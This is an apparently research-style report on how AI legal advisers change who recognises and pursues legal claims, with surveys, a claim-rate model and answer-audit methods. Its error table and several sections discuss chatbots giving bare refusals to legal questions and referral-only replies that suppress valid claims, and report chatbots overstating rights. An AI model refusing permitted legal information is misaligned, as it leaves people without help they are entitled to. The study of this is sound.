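# How AI advice can change who recognises and pursues their legal rights, and how to measure it

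## How an injury becomes a legal claim, and where AI advice enters

When people suspect that an employer, a landlord or a shop has treated them unlawfully, many now ask an AI assistant what their rights are. The reply can affect whether they pursue the matter. They may drop a good case if it understates their rights, or start a bad one if it overstates them. If the quality of the replies varies with the person or the problem, who obtains a remedy will change too. Measuring these effects requires knowing what people did about legal problems before chatbots. Mostly they did not go to a lawyer or a court, and sociologists of law have studied the reasons for more than forty years.

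In this report, an entitlement is something the law gives a person, such as a refund, a benefit, a repair or protection from dismissal. A claim is a request for a remedy, made to the party the person holds responsible or to a court, tribunal, ombudsman or agency. An AI adviser is any AI assistant that people ask about their rights, whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or one run by a company or public body. Its deployer is the organisation that makes it available to the public.

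### A tenant with a broken heater

Suppose a tenant's heater in England stops working in November. Under English law, the landlord of an ordinary short let must keep the heating in repair, but he only has to fix a fault once he knows about it, so the tenant has to tell him. The tenant asks a chatbot how to keep a cold flat warm without spending much.

At this point the tenant has an entitlement but no claim. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) call the steps from one to the other naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been harmful. A tenant who thinks old flats are just cold has not named the injury. The article gives the example of asbestosis, which became a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years of installing insulation.

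The next stage is blaming, in which the person attributes the injury to someone else's fault. They must believe that they have been wronged and that something might be done about it, however unlikely. A tenant who puts the problem down to the weather, or thinks he broke the thermostat himself, has not blamed anyone in this sense. Claiming happens when the person takes the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asks for a remedy. Texting the landlord to ask him to send someone round is a claim, but grumbling to a sister is not. The claim becomes a dispute if the landlord refuses, offers to pay half, or stalls in a way that the tenant reads as refusal.

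Felstiner and colleagues held that most potential claims are lost in these early steps. People do not notice the injury, notice it but hold nobody responsible, or complain to friends but never to the party at fault. They compared studying law only through courts to studying politics only through votes, when most people do not vote in most elections. The early losses are also hard to study because no institution records the tenant who copes with a cold home by buying a thicker coat, and asking shipyard workers about their breathing may lead them to recognise that they have a disease. Such unseen injuries can sometimes be estimated from population data. The article is a framework with examples, and its evidence on these losses comes from a handful of earlier studies of consumers and accident victims.

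Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforming the courts could add to existing advantages, though they did not test this. The access-to-justice programmes of the time waived court fees, set up small claims courts and paid for legal services, all of which help people who already have a dispute. If class, education and social contacts affect who gets that far, better courts give a further advantage to those who do. A simpler court form helps a tenant who has written to the landlord and been refused, but not one who puts on a coat and never complains.

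### The household survey of 1980

In the same journal issue, Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981) reported a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five federal court districts: South Carolina, eastern Pennsylvania, eastern Wisconsin, New Mexico and central California. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years, whether the household had sought redress from the other side, and what came of it. Most money problems counted only if they involved $1,000 or more (roughly $4,000 today), but discrimination and serious landlord problems had no minimum value.

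About 40 percent of households reported at least one such grievance. Of the grievances that had ended, either by agreement or because everyone gave up, 71.8 percent led to a claim. The other side rejected or resisted 62.6 percent of the claims, and 68 percent of claimants eventually got some or all of what they asked for. Miller and Sarat drew the results as a pyramid showing how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each level. In their study, torts are accidents, injuries and damage to property.

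| Per 1,000 grievances | All problems | Torts | Discrimination | After divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Disputes with a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Only 29.4 percent of people with a discrimination grievance made a claim, compared with about 80 percent or more for every other kind of problem. Another 26.6 percent complained without asking for anything. Of those who did claim, 58 percent got nothing. Miller and Sarat offered several explanations for the low claim rate: it is easier to keep looking for a job than to fight for one the employer has already made unattractive, claimants get a reputation as troublemakers, and many people were unsure whether what had happened to them was illegal. People who had experienced discrimination before were less likely to claim the next time,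 but those whose earlier grievance had become an open dispute were more likely to.

Miller and Sarat reported a claiming rate of 72 percent and concluded that Americans are assertive when the stakes are substantial. This is compatible with the account by Felstiner and colleagues. The survey defined a grievance as a belief that one is entitled to something another party controls, so everyone it counted had already finished naming and blaming. The tenant in the coat would have reported no grievance. The survey also relied on one person to speak for the whole household and left out households without telephones. Nobody checked whether the grievances had legal merit, so the 28 percent who did not claim include some who were right not to.

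In the survey, income made no difference to whether a household reported a grievance, but claiming rose steadily with income. With other factors held constant, households earning over $30,000 were about 20 percentage points more likely to claim than those earning under $10,000. However, household characteristics alone cut the error in predicting who would claim by only 1.9 percent. Adding the household's legal experience, the type of problem and whether the opponent was an organisation increased the reduction to 24 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from the problem and the opponent. A change in advice about one area of law could therefore shift claiming much more than a change in advice to one kind of household.

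### Why people do not claim

Many people never think of their problem as a legal one. For *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, Sandefur (2014) interviewed 668 adults in a midwestern city about situations such as eviction, unpaid wages and disputed bills, and asked them to pick descriptions that fitted. They described 9 percent of the situations as legal and 56 percent as bad luck, part of life or God's plan. They used or considered using a lawyer in 39 percent of the situations they saw as legal and 14 percent of the others.

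Sandefur's study is a legal-needs survey. Interviewers in these surveys describe concrete problems and avoid the word "legal", so that people can report an unlawful dismissal without knowing that it was unlawful. The largest recent government survey of this kind in England and Wales, with 10,324 interviews, found that half of adults had faced at least one such problem in the previous 18 months, and that 11 percent of those adults had seen it as legal when it began (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024, *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report*). For half of the people with a problem, the most formal step they took was self-help, meaning the internet, leaflets, friends or talking to the other side. Another 24 percent got legal or professional help, 12 percent used a formal process such as an ombudsman, mediation or a court, and 8 percent did nothing.

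The share of people who see a problem as legal depends on how the question is asked and which problems are included. In *Report of the Pilot Victorian Legal Understanding and Lawyer Use (V-LULU) Survey*, Pleasence and Balmer (2025) found a share of 29 percent for contentious issues among 3,501 adults in the Australian state of Victoria. The share was 48 percent for divorce but only 4 percent for government payments, even though the law determines who is entitled to those payments.

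As people expect, cost deters some from using a lawyer. Ames and colleagues found that 30 percent of people who had not used a solicitor or barrister gave cost as a reason, rising to 49 percent in the poorest households. But people can also act without a lawyer, and a tenant can text a landlord for free. In the city Sandefur studied, cost was a factor in 17 percent of the cases where people sought no outside advice. More often, people felt they didn't need advice (46 percent) or believed it would make no difference (24 percent).

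Self-blame and fear of retaliation are harder to detect with a questionnaire. Bumiller (1987), in *Victims in the Shadow of the Law*, combined data on 560 discrimination cases from a 1980 survey of 5,000 households with long interviews of 18 people in Milwaukee and Los Angeles who had let their cases drop. The interviewees talked about the harm their opponent could do them, blamed themselves, or thought the situation was inevitable. Most thought that protesting would damage their livelihood. Bumiller concluded that social and psychological factors, rather than a lack of information or resources, explained the inaction. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish this for discrimination in general, let alone for refunds and repairs. Still, this is the hardest finding in this literature to reconcile with the expectation that better information will produce more claims.

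People also seem to learn resignation from experience. Sandefur (2007), in *The Importance of Doing Nothing*, ran focus groups with low- and low-to-moderate-income residents of a midwestern city about money and housing problems they had left alone. Their reasons were shame, a sense of having too little power, fear, gratitude and frustrated resignation, and the last three reflected earlier experiences. Greene, in *Race, Class, and Access to Civil Justice*, found that bad experiences with criminal justice also affected whether people sought help with civil problems.

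A 2023 survey of more than 17,000 adults in England and Wales by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers there, found that people who did not understand their rights and responsibilities when a problem arose were more likely to end up with an unmet legal need. This gap and the gap for not knowing where to find good advice were the widest in the survey. People who know their rights also differ from others in confidence and education, so we cannot tell from the survey how much a correct answer at the outset would have changed the outcome.

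### A path that doubles back

Hammerslev (2023), in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming framework and found that people do not necessarily go through the three steps once and in order, as researchers had come to assume. People name, blame and claim repeatedly, and a problem may become a legal case, develop in another direction or stay where it was. The institutions around a person, and the people they discuss the problem with, strongly influence which of these happens.

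This criticism of the 1981 article is a little harsh. Felstiner and colleagues had already called the steps unstable and incomplete, and wrote that people redefine their grievances in response to opponents, agents, companions and intimates. The later work adds evidence from many cases. Because the steps are unstable, a person can also go back through them. The tenant may text the landlord, be told that the heater worked fine for the last tenant, and decide that the problem was probably the thermostat. Anything the tenant reads or hears that evening can lead them to drop a claim they had already formed.

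### What an AI adviser can change

The tenant asked how to keep a cold flat warm. A reply about draught excluders and thermal curtains would be accurate and helpful, but the heater would stay broken. If the adviser also mentioned, without being asked, that landlords normally have to repair the heating, the reply would move the tenant through naming and much of blaming. At this stage the adviser's effect depends mostly on what it volunteers, and both replies would pass a test that checks only for false statements.

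Blaming depends on how the reply treats the tenant's own part in the problem. If the tenant mentions having turned the thermostat to full the night before, the reply can focus on misuse or on the landlord's duty. Felstiner and colleagues argued that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an injury or to voice a grievance about it. A reply can also send the tenant to the wrong party, or leave the tenant sure of being wronged but also sure that nothing can be done, which by Felstiner and colleagues' definition is not yet a grievance.

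At the claiming stage, AI advice covers whom to write to, what to ask for, what evidence to keep and how long there is to act. A remark that it may not be worth falling out with the landlord can lead a tenant to drop the claim. Overstated advice can also do harm at this stage, since a tenant who reads that tenants may stop paying rent until the heating works could lose the flat.

Lawyers have always had some of this power. Felstiner and colleagues drew on Stewart Macaulay's study of consumers who took complaints about products to lawyers. The lawyers typically "cooled out" these clients, persuading them that the complaint was not serious, could not be remedied or was not worth the trouble, partly to avoid offending businesses that might become clients. A similar conflict of interest can arise when the company deploying an AI adviser has a stake in the answer, as when a shop's chatbot answers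 questions about refunds or a letting agency's chatbot answers questions about heaters.

Most people who reach a lawyer have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it. Pleasence and Balmer's survey sorts help, from lawyers and other sources, into four levels: generic information, which is the same for everyone; personalised information, which sets out the options for one person's situation; advice, which adds analysis and a recommendation; and delegation, where someone else takes the problem over. A leaflet is generic information. Search engine results mostly are too, since the reader has to choose the search words, pick among the pages and decide which rule fits. A lawyer supplies advice or takes the case on. In Victoria, people turned to offline sources more when they wanted more personal help, but they often failed to get it. Of those who sought help with a contentious issue,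 15 percent got none and a further 24 percent got a lower level than they wanted.

An AI adviser breaks that pattern by producing something in the form of personalised information or advice for the effort of a web search. A solicitor can ask to see the tenancy agreement and may notice what the client has left out, whereas a chatbot has only what the tenant typed unless it asks for more. The tenant wrote that account without knowing which facts matter in law.

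The exchange is also private. Anyone can read a leaflet and object to a mistake in it, but only the tenant sees the chatbot's reply, and the tenant is badly placed to spot an error. Privacy also makes it harder for people to discover that they share a problem. Felstiner and colleagues described a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages from the police over a strip search at a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They had learned from the broadcast that what had happened to them was a wrong with a remedy, and that it had happened to others. Fifty tenants in one block could each ask a chatbot about their own heater and never find out about the others.

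People ask chatbots for advice while they are still unsure. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a research announcement from the British legal charity JUSTICE, reports that around one in six people in the UK with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. Some of them wrote of being frightened of court or worried about losing their job, and some asked outright for emotional support, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. People used to have these conversations with a friend or relative, at the stage where Felstiner and colleagues thought most grievances end. They also observed that counselling can remove the moral content from a dispute and spread the responsibility more widely. A kind reply that calms a worried tenant might do the same, though nobody has shown that it does. Only 6 percent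 of the users in the JUSTICE study had no other source of help, so people often have other advice to compare with a bad answer.

How much an AI's answer matters probably depends on what was holding the person back. The tenant only needed to learn that the landlord has to repair the heating, and could then act on it with a text message. The people Bumiller interviewed were afraid of what their opponents could do to them, and an accurate account of discrimination law would not have reduced that fear.

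## Deciding what to measure

A test that only marks answers right or wrong would treat a reply that understates a tenant's rights the same as one that overstates them. To learn how its AI adviser affects claiming, a deployer has to sort errors by what people are likely to do after reading them. It also has to decide which changes in claiming would be improvements, and people disagree about that.

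### How an answer can go wrong

The table shows how the main kinds of error might look to the tenant with the broken heater. The effects in the last column are predictions.

| Error | What the tenant might read | Likely effect on claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Understatement | Landlords only have to repair heating if the tenancy agreement says so | Fewer valid claims, or claims for too little |
| Overstatement | Tenants can stop paying rent until the heating works | More invalid claims, and valid ones pursued in ways that backfire |
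| Omission | Landlords must repair the heating (with nothing on reporting the fault or complaining to the council) | Valid claims that stall or come too late |
| Wrong jurisdiction or outdated rule | An American state's rules on withholding rent | Could go either way |
| Bare refusal | I can't help with legal questions | Little change if the tenant asks elsewhere, fewer valid claims if not |
| Correct but discouraging | Landlords must repair the heating, but these disputes are stressful and drag on | Fewer valid claims |

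Only some mistakes in AI advice affect whether people pursue their rights. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) calls a statement consequential if a reasonable lay user might act differently because of it. Its main example is someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot that answers yes can cite a genuine rule, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asks on day 20 is unaffected by this mistake, but someone who asks on day 40 gives up an appeal that is still open. Overstating a right tends to lead people to claim, but overstating a deadline is more dangerous than understating it, because a person who has 30 days and is told 60 may wait until it is too late.

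*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, has a separate category for wrong time limits. One example is an answer that gives the general limitation period for civil claims as two years when it is three. The example fits Chinese law, where the limit was two years until 2017, so a model that learned the old rule would tell people who still had time to bring a claim that they were too late.

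Omissions are harder to find than false statements. A checker can compare a false statement with the statute, but nothing in the reply shows that it left out a complaint route. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-drafted legal documents, where the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

Lawyers who read chatbot conversations notice many omissions. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, took 65 American court cases about people who gave legal advice without a licence, turned the clients' situations into questions, and put them to 23 chatbots. Four attorneys reviewed ten conversations each and found that the chatbots did not ask for facts on which the advice depended. In conversations about car accidents, the chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, though the reviewing attorney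 said that clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. When homeowners wanted to stop a foreclosure sale, the chatbots suggested ways to do so, such as filing for bankruptcy, but did not ask whether they would do better to sell the house themselves.

The attorneys also saw chatbots suggest opening demands that were too low. A count of claims would miss this understatement because the person still makes a claim. The immigration attorney worried that the advice would discourage people from seeking relief that the law offers. These are predictions by four experts, and nobody followed a real user to see what happened.

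The effect of an answer based on the wrong country's law depends on which country's law is more generous. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5 percent of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3 percent of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, replies in English were often generic or compared several countries. Real questions usually contain more clues about the user's country, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. They do suggest that the people most at risk are English speakers outside the United States and immigrants who write in the language of a country they have left. *WildSEEK* (2026),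 another benchmark, penalises replies that apply American law without saying so when the user's country is unknown.

Refusals used to be more common. In 2023, Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models favoured replies that avoided seeming to give specific legal advice and suggested seeing a lawyer. The 2026 version dropped this preference. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave the kind of advice that American courts reserve for lawyers 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all 23 models, the rate was 58.4 percent, counting both good and bad advice, and newer models had higher rates.

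Taranukhin and Shwartz object to blanket refusals because they withhold information that the law clearly supports. How a refusal affects claiming depends on where the person goes next. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 81 percent of replies suggested a lawyer or legal aid, though the rate fell after the first exchange. Most people with a legal problem never consult a lawyer, so someone who receives only a referral may well not pursue the problem further.

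The best evidence that wording alone can change whether people claim comes from letters. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013) reports a trial in which a British financial firm varied the letters it sent to almost 200,000 former customers whom it might have misled. Anyone who rang to say they had been misled got a refund, whichever letter they had received. The firm's own letter had a response rate of 1.5 percent. The best combination of changes, which included clearer bullet points at the top, 40 percent less text, a sentence saying that a claim took five minutes and a reminder, raised the rate to almost 12 percent. The age group least likely to respond also shifted from middle-aged customers to young ones.

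A newer experiment found much smaller effects. Belton, Human and colleagues (2026), in *Motor finance redress scheme firm-led communications*, asked 10,006 British adults to imagine receiving one of five letters about compensation for a car loan. Of those shown the plainest legal version, 70 percent said they were likely to join the scheme, compared with 67 to 72 percent for the other letters. The most insistent letter, with urgent calls to action and prominent sums of money, had the lowest share, and people found it less trustworthy.

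The studies' results probably differ so much because the 2013 customers had to notice a letter, open it and make a phone call, while the 2026 participants only had to read one on a screen and say what they would do. People who have asked a chatbot a question will read the reply, which makes them more like the 2026 participants, but they still have to act on it. Neither study tested a letter meant to discourage people.

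### From answers to claims

Errors only change claiming if people ask the adviser and act on what it says. For a group of people who all have a valid claim, the share who go on to make it is:

claim rate = a[s·c1 + (1−s)·c0] + (1−a)·b

The part in square brackets is the claim rate among people who ask. It averages the rates after a correct answer (c1) and a wrong one (c0), weighted by how many people get each. The last part covers people who do not ask, whose claim rate does not change. The table gives invented values for two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 entitled people.

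| Term | Meaning | A | B | How a deployer could estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Share who claim without the adviser | 30% | 20% | Estimates of unclaimed entitlements, with court and complaint records |
| a | Share who ask the adviser | 60% | 30% | Usage logs, set against an estimate of how many people are entitled |
| s | Share of askers who get a correct answer | 90% | 70% | An answer audit, repeated for different kinds of asker |
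| c1 | Share who claim after a correct answer | 50% | 50% | A randomised experiment, then a follow-up survey of users |
| c0 | Share who claim after a wrong answer | 5% | 5% | The same experiment and survey |

Without the adviser, 300 people in group A claim. With it, 600 people ask. Of these, 540 get a correct answer and 270 of them claim, while 60 get a wrong answer and 3 of them claim. The 400 who never ask make 120 claims, as they would have anyway, so the group makes 393 claims in all. The same steps take group B from 200 claims to 249.5. (These are averages, hence the half.)

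Valid claims therefore rise from 500 to 642.5. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 100 claims to 143.5. The total also hides 28.5 claims lost to wrong answers, because correct answers added 171. Of the 60 people in group A who got a wrong answer, 18 would have claimed without the adviser but only 3 did, a loss of 15 claims. Group B lost 13.5 claims in the same way. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, argue that this is a general problem with AI legal services, because success with most users masks the failures that affect a few and so weakens the provider's reason to fix them.

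Even the amount of suppression depends on what the service is compared with. Compared with an adviser that is always right, its wrong answers suppress 67.5 claims, 40.5 of them in group B. A comparison with no adviser shows whether people would have been better off without the service, while a comparison with a perfect adviser shows how much could be gained by improving it.

The gap in this example comes more from the groups' difference in use than from their difference in accuracy. If group B's answers were as accurate as group A's, the gap would be 116.5 claims. If group B asked as often as group A but kept its less accurate answers, the gap would fall to 94, which is smaller than it was before the adviser existed. But the number of claims suppressed in group B would double, from 13.5 to 27. A deployer that promotes a flawed adviser to people who rarely use it can therefore narrow the gap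 while harming more of them.

All this assumes that people who ask would otherwise have claimed at their group's usual rate, which is often untrue. People who look up their rights may already have been angry enough to act. Suppose the 600 askers in group A would have claimed at a rate of 40 percent without the adviser and the 400 others at 15 percent, which still averages 30 percent. Group A then makes 333 claims with the adviser, a gain of 33 instead of 93, and the wrong answers suppress 21 claims instead of 15. If the people who ask are instead mostly frightened or unsure and would have given up, the adviser adds more claims than the example suggests. Comparing users with non-users cannot separate these possibilities, because the two groups differed before anyone used the adviser.

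Using a single c0 for all errors is also a simplification. A claim rate of 5 percent suits people who are told they have no rights, but people who get a bare refusal may go on claiming at about their usual rate, and people who read an exaggerated account of a real right may claim more often than those who got a correct answer. A deployer with enough data can use a separate share and claim rate for each kind of error. The tone of correct answers affects c1, so an adviser could pass every accuracy test and still reduce claiming.

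### People with no valid claim

The same formula works for people who have a grievance but no valid claim, such as a tenant who broke the heater by misusing it. Among these people, a correct answer should lower the claim rate, and an answer that overstates their rights should raise it.

Suppose each group also has 1,000 such people, of whom 10 percent would claim without the adviser, 4 percent after a correct answer and 40 percent after a wrong one. With the same use and accuracy as before, invalid claims fall from 100 to 85.6 in group A and rise from 100 to 114.4 in group B, so the total stays at 200. An analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the adviser had no effect on invalid claims, although its wrong answers prompted 45 and its correct answers prevented 45. Most of the prevented claims were in group A, and most of the prompted ones were in group B.

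Making a claim that fails costs time and sometimes money, and the person on the other side has to deal with it too. Some valid claims are also not worth making. Amir and colleagues use the example of Joe, whose airline is reluctant to refund a $50 ticket for a cancelled flight. Joe would not pay a lawyer $500 to get it back, but he might pay $10 for an AI adviser. If he has a 90 percent chance of winning, he can expect to come out $35 ahead. But some courts penalise people who file documents that cite cases an AI made up. If Joe also runs a 10 percent risk of a $500 penalty, he can expect to lose $15, and he may not know that the risk exists. (The odds and the size of the penalty are invented.)

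### Which result counts as good

Felstiner and colleagues, whose account of naming, blaming and claiming starts from the injured person, suspected that American society had too little conflict. They thought a healthy social order keeps the barriers to claiming as low as possible. They attributed the common complaint about too much litigation to people who judge from the position of courts with limited resources.

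Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that people can make too many or too few claims for society as a whole. People who sue ignore both the legal costs they impose on others and the good they do by making harmful behaviour more expensive. Joe ignores the legal fees the airline pays because of his claim. He also ignores the benefit to other passengers if enough claims like his lead the airline to pay refunds without contesting them. Cheap advice will increase the number of claims, and whether that helps depends on how far the claims change the behaviour of airlines and landlords.

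*Access to What?* (Sandefur, 2019) defines the aim as lawful resolution, meaning that a problem ends in a way that satisfies the law, whether or not a lawyer or a court was involved. Access expands when more people and problems reach lawful resolution, and it is equal when every group has the same chance of reaching it. A tenant whose landlord mends the heater after one text message has had access to justice, while one whose landlord ignores three formal letters has not, even though the second tenant would score higher on a count of claims. By this standard, claims are a useful measure only as far as they lead to repairs and refunds.

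A company that answers complaints, or a court with a long queue, may want fewer disputes. But a claim becomes a dispute only if the other side resists it, so the number of disputes depends on how that side behaves as well as on the adviser.

How the two groups compare depends on the goal. For comparison, the table also includes two deliberately bad advisers, one that tells everybody they have a claim and one that tells everybody they have none.

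| | No adviser | Adviser in the example | Always says yes | Always says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 700 | 842.5 | 1,180 | 451 |
| Valid claims | 500 | 642.5 | 710 | 305 |
| Invalid claims | 200 | 200 | 470 | 146 |
| Gap in valid claims between A and B | 100 | 143.5 | 130 | 5 (B ahead) |

The adviser in the example succeeds if the goal is more claims, or more valid claims, but fails if the goal is equal take-up. If the goal is fewer disputes, the result depends on how landlords and shops respond. Disputes rise by a fifth if they reject the same proportion of claims as before, but do not change if they reject only the invalid ones.

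A deployer that pursues any one of these goals alone can also end up favouring bad advice. The adviser that always says yes produces the most valid claims, but also more than twice as many invalid ones as before. The adviser that always says no nearly eliminates the gap between the groups and produces the fewest claims to dispute, because it talks almost everyone who asks out of pursuing their rights. A shop that judged its chatbot by the number of complaints would have reason to prefer this adviser.

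A deployer can avoid much of this by counting valid and invalid claims separately for each group, and by reporting the claims that wrong answers suppressed or prompted without subtracting them from the gains. Readers can use those counts to judge the results by most of the competing standards, but they cannot recover the counts from a total. The deployer should still state its goal before seeing the results, since almost any set of figures will look good by one of these standards.

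None of these counts shows whether a person who did not claim made a reasonable choice. Felstiner and colleagues accepted that taking action is not always right. The people Bumiller interviewed about discrimination feared for their livelihoods, and some of them may have judged the risk correctly. Belton and colleagues partly allowed for this by measuring "informed intent", which counted people only if they said they were likely to join the compensation scheme and also scored above the median on six questions about how it worked. Of the four redesigned letters, only the one in plain English significantly raised informed intent. The deployer of an AI adviser could go further and count everyone who understood their entitlement, including those who then decided not to claim.

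## Checking what the assistant says about people's entitlements

An answer audit puts prepared questions to an AI adviser and scores the replies against the law. It gives the deployer an estimate of s, the share of askers who get a correct answer. It should also record whether the wrong answers tend to overstate or understate people's entitlements.

### Building the audit

For an assistant that serves tenants in England, the best source of test questions is what tenants have already asked. Ryan and Hardie, in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, used six questions typical of those that reach the Open University's online law clinic. The alternative is to generate questions from official guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) used this method to produce 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from gov.uk, the British government's website. That is far more than a clinic could write by hand,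 and each question comes with an official answer. But a question generated from a page on deposit protection already uses the page's vocabulary, whereas a real tenant may type "landlord wont give money back says carpet ruined". The deployer should keep the tenant's wording in the test.

The deployer's log holds only questions that people thought to ask, so the deployer should add cases from advice charities and tribunals. It also needs questions to which the right answer is no. *HireWatch* (2026), a benchmark on American employment law, contains 50 unlawful job-interview questions and 150 lawful ones, so a model that objected to every question would be wrong on three quarters of them.

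The test should include extra questions on rare, high-stakes topics, but the deployer then has to reweight the results to match the log. Suppose eviction makes up 5 percent of the questions in the log and 30 percent of those in the test. If the assistant is right on 60 percent of eviction questions and 90 percent of the others, its raw score is 81 percent, but s, which weights each topic by its share of the log, is 88.5 percent.

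The tester then fixes the place and the date. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025, it used a British internet address and reset the computer to the same state between runs so that earlier searches could not affect later answers. Ryan and Hardie found that first answers often relied on American law without making this obvious. For most questions, they had to ask whether any English law covered the problem. A tenant who has not noticed that the answer relies on American law will not ask this follow-up, so the audit should score the first reply, and some questions should not name the country.

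A housing specialist should write the correct answer before seeing any replies, because a fluent reply can sway the person marking it. The answer should list the points a reply needs to cover, since markers can only spot omissions by checking against such a list. For the broken heater, the list might include the landlord's duty to repair, the need to report the fault, the option of complaining to the council, and a warning not to simply stop paying rent. Each point should cite its legal source, as the items in *HireWatch* do, so that others can check it.

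One specialist can be wrong or idiosyncratic. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study of 15 countries, used a two-expert design to reduce the bias of people evaluating their own work. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts independently marked answers about tenancy law in New South Wales. Their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If specialists still disagree after discussion, the law may be unsettled, and the answer key should accept a reply that explains this.

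Testers should ask each question many times, because the same words can produce different answers. If an assistant gets a question wrong 10 percent of the time, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, ten runs have a 35 percent chance, and thirty runs have about a 4 percent chance. Ten correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of about 26 percent. Testers should also spread the repeats over several weeks, since the company behind a model can change it without notice. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks.

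The last step is to score each reply. Liang and colleagues break it into "material claims", which are statements about a rule, deadline, amount, remedy or next step that could affect what the user does. A specialist can mark each claim as correct, understated, overstated, or wrong with no clear direction, and add any required point that is missing. Some errors should fail the whole reply. Liang and colleagues treat a reply as untrustworthy if it contains even one serious failure, such as an unsupported deadline or a dangerous omission. Vals AI (2025), which tested AI products on 200 American legal research questions, gave accuracy 50 percent of the marks, citations 40 percent and readability 10 percent. That weighting may suit lawyers, who check what they read, but a tenant could be badly misled by an inaccurate answer that still earned half the marks for its citations and readability.

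### The Which? test

In its test published in November 2025, Which? asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, which left 228 answers in total. Which? experts, including staff from its legal and money helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT on 64 percent. Because these scores combine all five criteria, Perplexity's score does not mean that 71 percent of its answers were right.

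Which? did not sort the errors by direction, but its examples give enough detail to do so. Some of the examples come from a companion article, Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*.

| Topic | What the tools got wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Slow broadband | AI Overviews and Meta AI: customers can leave any contract free of penalty. This holds only for providers signed up to a voluntary code | Overstated |
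| Bad building work | Gemini: withhold the builder's money. This can be a breach of contract and weaken the customer's case | Overstated |
| Cancelled flight | Copilot: passengers always get a full refund | Overstated |
| Flight compensation | All the tools: the airline must be at fault. In fact it has to prove extraordinary circumstances, and may owe money even then | Understated |
| Tax-free savings | ChatGPT and Copilot: accepted a £25,000 yearly allowance that the testers had made up. The limit was £20,000 | Overstated |
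| Tax refund | ChatGPT and Perplexity: linked to firms with high fees beside the free official service | Neither, but the person may keep less of the refund |

Most of these examples overstate people's rights, but they cannot show whether overstatement is more common than understatement, because Which? chose them to illustrate the risks and did not publish a count of errors. The one clear understatement is also the only error in the table that every tool made. Which? advises people to get a second and third opinion from other AI tools, but a passenger who did that would have read the same discouraging answer each time and might reasonably have become surer that there was nothing to claim.

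The number of answers also shows that Which? asked each tool each question once, so some of the differences between tools may be due to chance. Each topic included a question with a deliberate mistake, such as the £25,000 allowance, or garbled wording. This is worth copying because people who misunderstand their rights often include the misunderstanding in their questions.

### Four cases from Georgia

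Georgia Appleseed, an American charity that helps families with school problems, ran a much smaller test after hearing from a mother whose son had been suspended for ten days for fighting. ChatGPT had told her that the school had probably broken federal law by not testing him for a disability, and had drafted a letter threatening legal action. Nothing she had described supported that claim, and she had never asked for an evaluation. She called the charity instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

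Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* reports a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four scenarios: a long suspension, a foster child's enrolment, special education and a disciplinary tribunal. The charity based the scenarios on real conversations between parents and its own AI tool, Seedmore. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the twelve replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Claude averaged 31.27 out of 40, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81. All three handled federal law reasonably well and wrote plainly, but they rarely mentioned Georgia's own statutes or local legal aid.

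Individual raters flagged five of the twelve replies (42 percent) as potentially harmful, three of them from ChatGPT. With so few replies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall share runs from about 19 to 68 percent. Even that interval is too narrow, because the replies come from only four scenarios and a hard scenario can cause every model to give a bad reply. With so few scenarios, the ranking of the chatbots is also unreliable.

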